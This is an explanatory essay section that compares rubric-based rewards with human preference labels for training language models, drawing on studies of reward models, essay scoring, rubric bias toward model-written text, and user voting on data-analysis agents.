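Most comparisons change the annotators, the data and the form of judgement at the same time. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, avoided this by having people rate two responses separately, scoring each out of five for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and then choose between them. The researchers trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B on either the ratings or the choices and tested them on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better answer is known.

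A reward model trained only on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and the best one trained from scratch on preferences scored 92.7. Training on ratings first and then on preferences gave 93.7, and further adjusting the model's weights raised this to 94.1. Neither type of label was clearly better on its own, but the two were complementary.

These helpfulness ratings are overall judgements of single responses, not rubric verdicts, so the main result compares absolute holistic scores with relative ones. The reward model trained on all five qualities comes closest to testing whether splitting judgements into criteria helps, and it scored 92.4, slightly below the model trained on helpfulness alone. But the five qualities were generic, and the advantage of rubrics in training seems to come largely from criteria written for each prompt.

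The choices did pick up differences that the ratings missed. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs. Some of that agreement is chance, because the interface didn't let annotators call two acceptable responses equal. Three people choosing at random between the two "slightly better" options would all agree a quarter of the time. The remainder suggests that people notice differences too small for a five-point scale, which is already finer than a yes-or-no criterion.

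### Essays and comparative judgement

Some schools use comparative judgement to assess writing. Teachers see two pieces at a time and choose the better one, and a statistical model turns many of these choices into a scale, much as the Bradley-Terry model does for language models. A harsh teacher and a generous one can make the same choice, so severity matters less than it does with marks. But the pupil learns only where the piece ranks, not what to improve.

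Model graders also seem to be better at giving one overall mark than several separate ones. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open models on three collections of student essays. They measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-70B, the best of the five.

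| Essay collection | What the model scored | Short prompt | Full scoring guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | One overall mark | 0.533 | 0.601 |
| DREsS | Three qualities | 0.414 | 0.394 |
| ELLIPSE | Six qualities | 0.321 | 0.235 |

The essays, scales and human raters all differ between the rows, so the fall from 0.601 to 0.321 can't be attributed to splitting the judgement. ELLIPSE contains essays by English learners, and the models marked grammar and conventions far more harshly than people did. Such a constant offset lowers kappa even if the model ranks the essays well. Kucia and colleagues suggest estimating the offset from a small set of human scores and correcting for it.

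Comparing the two prompt columns is fairer because the essays stay the same. Detailed guidelines improved agreement on the single overall mark but lowered it when the model had to score several qualities. This fits the finding in *Rubrics as Rewards* that a grader can do well when it reads the criteria and gives one rating. However, the models are several generations old, and newer graders may handle long guidelines better.

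### When the rubric preferred the model to the expert

The Meta technical report *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a rubric made a grader's bias worse. The researchers removed one section, such as the introduction, from published computer-science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 write a replacement of similar length. The same two models then judged the replacements against the originals.

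Without a rubric, the judges preferred the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge. With a standard rubric, which a model generated for each paper, the model's section scored higher every time.

The rubrics mostly listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey, so they rewarded a "mini-paper" that restated everything and penalised experts for leaving things out on purpose. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same bias towards inclusion in medical rubrics. Averaging may have added to the effect, because a total over many criteria varies less than a single choice, so a modest but steady bias can decide nearly every comparison.

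Li and colleagues assume that the expert's section is the better one. That is plausible for well-written papers, but nobody asked readers to choose between the originals and the replacements, so the study doesn't establish how often the graders were wrong. Models also did both the rubric grading and the holistic judging. The study therefore shows that a model grading with a rubric can do worse, by this standard, than the same kind of model judging freely, but it isn't direct evidence about labels from people.

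The researchers used the same assumption to repair the rubrics. An optimising model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for generating the rubrics so that expert sections would outscore model ones "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". They used eight papers for this and checked the results on five others, where the expert sections' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 over seven rounds and the model sections' average fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The new criteria rewarded selection and economy instead of coverage.

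They then trained Qwen3.5-27B against the learned rubrics and used a different model as the judge in the final tests. They scaled the scores so that the human original gets 10.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Story continuations | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

The rubrics didn't always rank the human first, even after this treatment. For paper sections, the researchers learned three rubric sets in succession and reported each writer's lowest score. On the second set, eight of the ten models outscored the human originals. If the originals are better, that set still ranked most of the models wrongly against them.

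There is little evidence from human judges. As Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out, Meta's Jason Weston announced in September 2026 that the team had "solved" the problem of low-quality AI writing, based on 38 human judgements. The researchers made these judgements themselves, without knowing which model had written each text. They preferred the trained model to an untrained 27-billion-parameter model by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on stories. These margins are large, and authors are well placed to judge sections of their own papers, but the comparisons did not include the expert originals or a policy trained on preference labels.

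### What people choose

People's choices are often the final test of a reward, but they also reflect people's habits. For *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a website where users submit a dataset and a question, read analyses by two anonymous AI agents, and vote for one. They collected 2,038 votes from 779 users. A vote records which analysis won but not why, so users could also tick reasons such as "More accurate" or "Better charts". The most common reason was "More complete".

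Three model judges also voted on 500 of these pairs. People chose the report with more figures 13.0% more often than the judges did on average, and the report with more pages 11.3% more often. The judges tended to prefer analyses with more tool calls, and their explanations focused on validation and statistical support. Good figures make an analysis easier to use, so the human preference is probably partly sound. But people may also have favoured reports that looked thorough, and a reward model trained on their votes would pass that preference on to the policy.

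A rubric could leave out the number of figures, but its writer would then be overruling the users and would need a reason to think they were wrong.

People sometimes prefer a policy trained with criteria. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of short stories and preferred the trained model's story to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons, whereas 38% would be expected if they had chosen independently at that rate. On medical questions, Mahmoud and colleagues found that model judges without a rubric usually preferred the untrained model to the trained one, even when training used a strong grader. The two studies differ in subject, reward and judge, so their results don't contradict each other. Neither study included a policy trained on human preference labels.

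### Cost, revision and disagreement

Most of the cost of preference labels comes at the start, when people compare responses. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five people judged each pair, which yielded 7,118 usable pairs. A reward model trained on the labels then scores each response in one pass, without writing any text. A rubric can cost very little to write if a model writes it, but a grader then has to read the criteria with every response. The main medical runs in *Chasing the Tail* each went through 5,000 prompts twice, with 16 responses per prompt each time, so a single run had 160,000 responses to grade. Preference labels therefore become cheaper relative to rubrics the more often developers reuse the reward model.

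Rubrics are much easier to revise than reward models trained on preference labels. If doctors decided that people should pinch a bleeding nose for 15 minutes instead of 10, an editor could change one number in the rubric and the next verdict would follow the new advice. A reward model would need more training on new preference pairs decided by the duration, and nobody could be sure it had learned the change. The advantage shrinks when every prompt has its own rubric, because the old advice may appear in hundreds of them.

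Developers can also remove criteria that work badly. *RAR^2* keeps only criteria that get stable verdicts and distinguish between the responses in a group. With two Qwen3 policies, this raised scores by an average of 3.1% and 3.7% over *Rubrics as Rewards*.

A reward model also gives no separate verdicts that a developer could check when a score looks strange. Asking labellers for their reasons helps a human reader, but it didn't help the reward model in Wang and colleagues' tests. A model trained to write out a justification before choosing scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while the same kind of model trained only on which response won scored 90.0.

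People who build preference datasets tend to treat disagreement as a defect and remove it. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements of each pair, then dropped pairs where these still differed widely or the average was close to zero. This removed roughly three pairs in ten and raised weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.878, but the higher figure describes only the pairs on which people already agreed. A policy trained on the remaining data learns little about cases where reasonable people differ.

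Keeping conflicting labels in the training data doesn't protect the minority either. If 60% of labellers prefer a long answer and 40% a short one, the Bradley-Terry model gives the long answer a reward 0.41 higher. A policy that maximises this reward will write long answers for everyone.

A rubric at least makes the disagreement easier to locate. Sparrow's raters agreed more about specific rules than about harm in general. Similarly, two doctors who differ over an answer about a nosebleed can find out whether they disagree about urgency or brevity. But each criterion still has only one weight, so somebody has to decide whose view prevails. A rubric makes that decision explicit, which is useful only if the people affected can see the rubric.

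### Combining criteria with comparisons

Developers can use rubrics and preference labels together. OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards combined written rules with a preference-trained reward model, and *OpenRubrics* derives its criteria from preference labels.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* still compares responses, but on one criterion at a time. A frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair of responses in a group, and a response's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The average reward is always one half, so the policy can't raise the average by exploiting a generous scale. The method also adds criteria gradually, one every 100 steps in the writing runs. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest.

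The researchers tested the two ideas separately on Qwen3-4B. The win rate in the table is against the untrained model on short fiction, with GPT-5.2 as judge. The last column covers HealthBench criteria that several medical professionals validated.

| Reward | Fiction win rate | HealthBench gain | Gain on validated criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% | 8.3% | 7.5% |
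| Comparisons only | 69.6% | – | – |
| Gradual criteria only | 55.7% | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Both | 73.9% | 14.6% | 25.4% |

Comparisons accounted for most of the improvement in fiction but added little on medical questions. According to the paper, this is because a grader can check whether an answer lists a drug's side effects without seeing another answer, while "a clear plot" is easier to judge side by side. If that's right, the best form of reward depends on the criterion, and one rubric could combine separate checks with comparisons. For example, the nosebleed rubric might check the warfarin instruction in each response on its own and compare responses on clarity.

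The drawback of comparing responses in pairs on each criterion is the number of judgements. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so a rubric with 13 criteria needs 364 comparisons per prompt, whereas rating each response once against the whole rubric needs only eight judgements. To reduce the number of comparisons, the paper suggests approximating the full set with a tournament, in which each response is compared with only a few well-chosen others.

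### What a fair comparison would need

No study described here compares a rubric with human preference labels while keeping everything else equal. *HelpSteer2-Preference* comes closest in method, because the same people judged the same responses in both formats. However, it didn't use rubrics written for each prompt or compare policies trained on each kind of label.

A fair experiment could use a few thousand prompts and randomly split qualified people into two groups, each with the same fixed number of hours. One group would choose between pairs of responses. The other would write and test criteria after reading the same pairs. Both groups would see the same responses, unlike in *Chasing the Tail*, where the refined rubrics drew on 16 leading models.

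The researchers would build the reward model and the rubric grader from the same base model, then train the same policy several times with each. Two more conditions would help explain any difference. In one, the grader would give a single overall score without a rubric. In the other, it would compare responses overall while seeing the rubric, which would separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of comparing. The researchers would need to test the policies throughout training, because the reward that produces the better policy at step 100 can produce the worse one by step 500.

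The hardest choice is how to test the trained policies. Scoring them with a rubric favours rubric training, as HealthBench probably does in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and counting overall votes favours preference training. A less biased test is possible for medical answers. Doctors who had seen neither the rubrics nor the labels could list the errors and dangerous omissions in each answer, and ordinary readers could say what they would do after reading it. For the father's nosebleed, the researchers could count how many readers would get help in time and how many would stop the warfarin.
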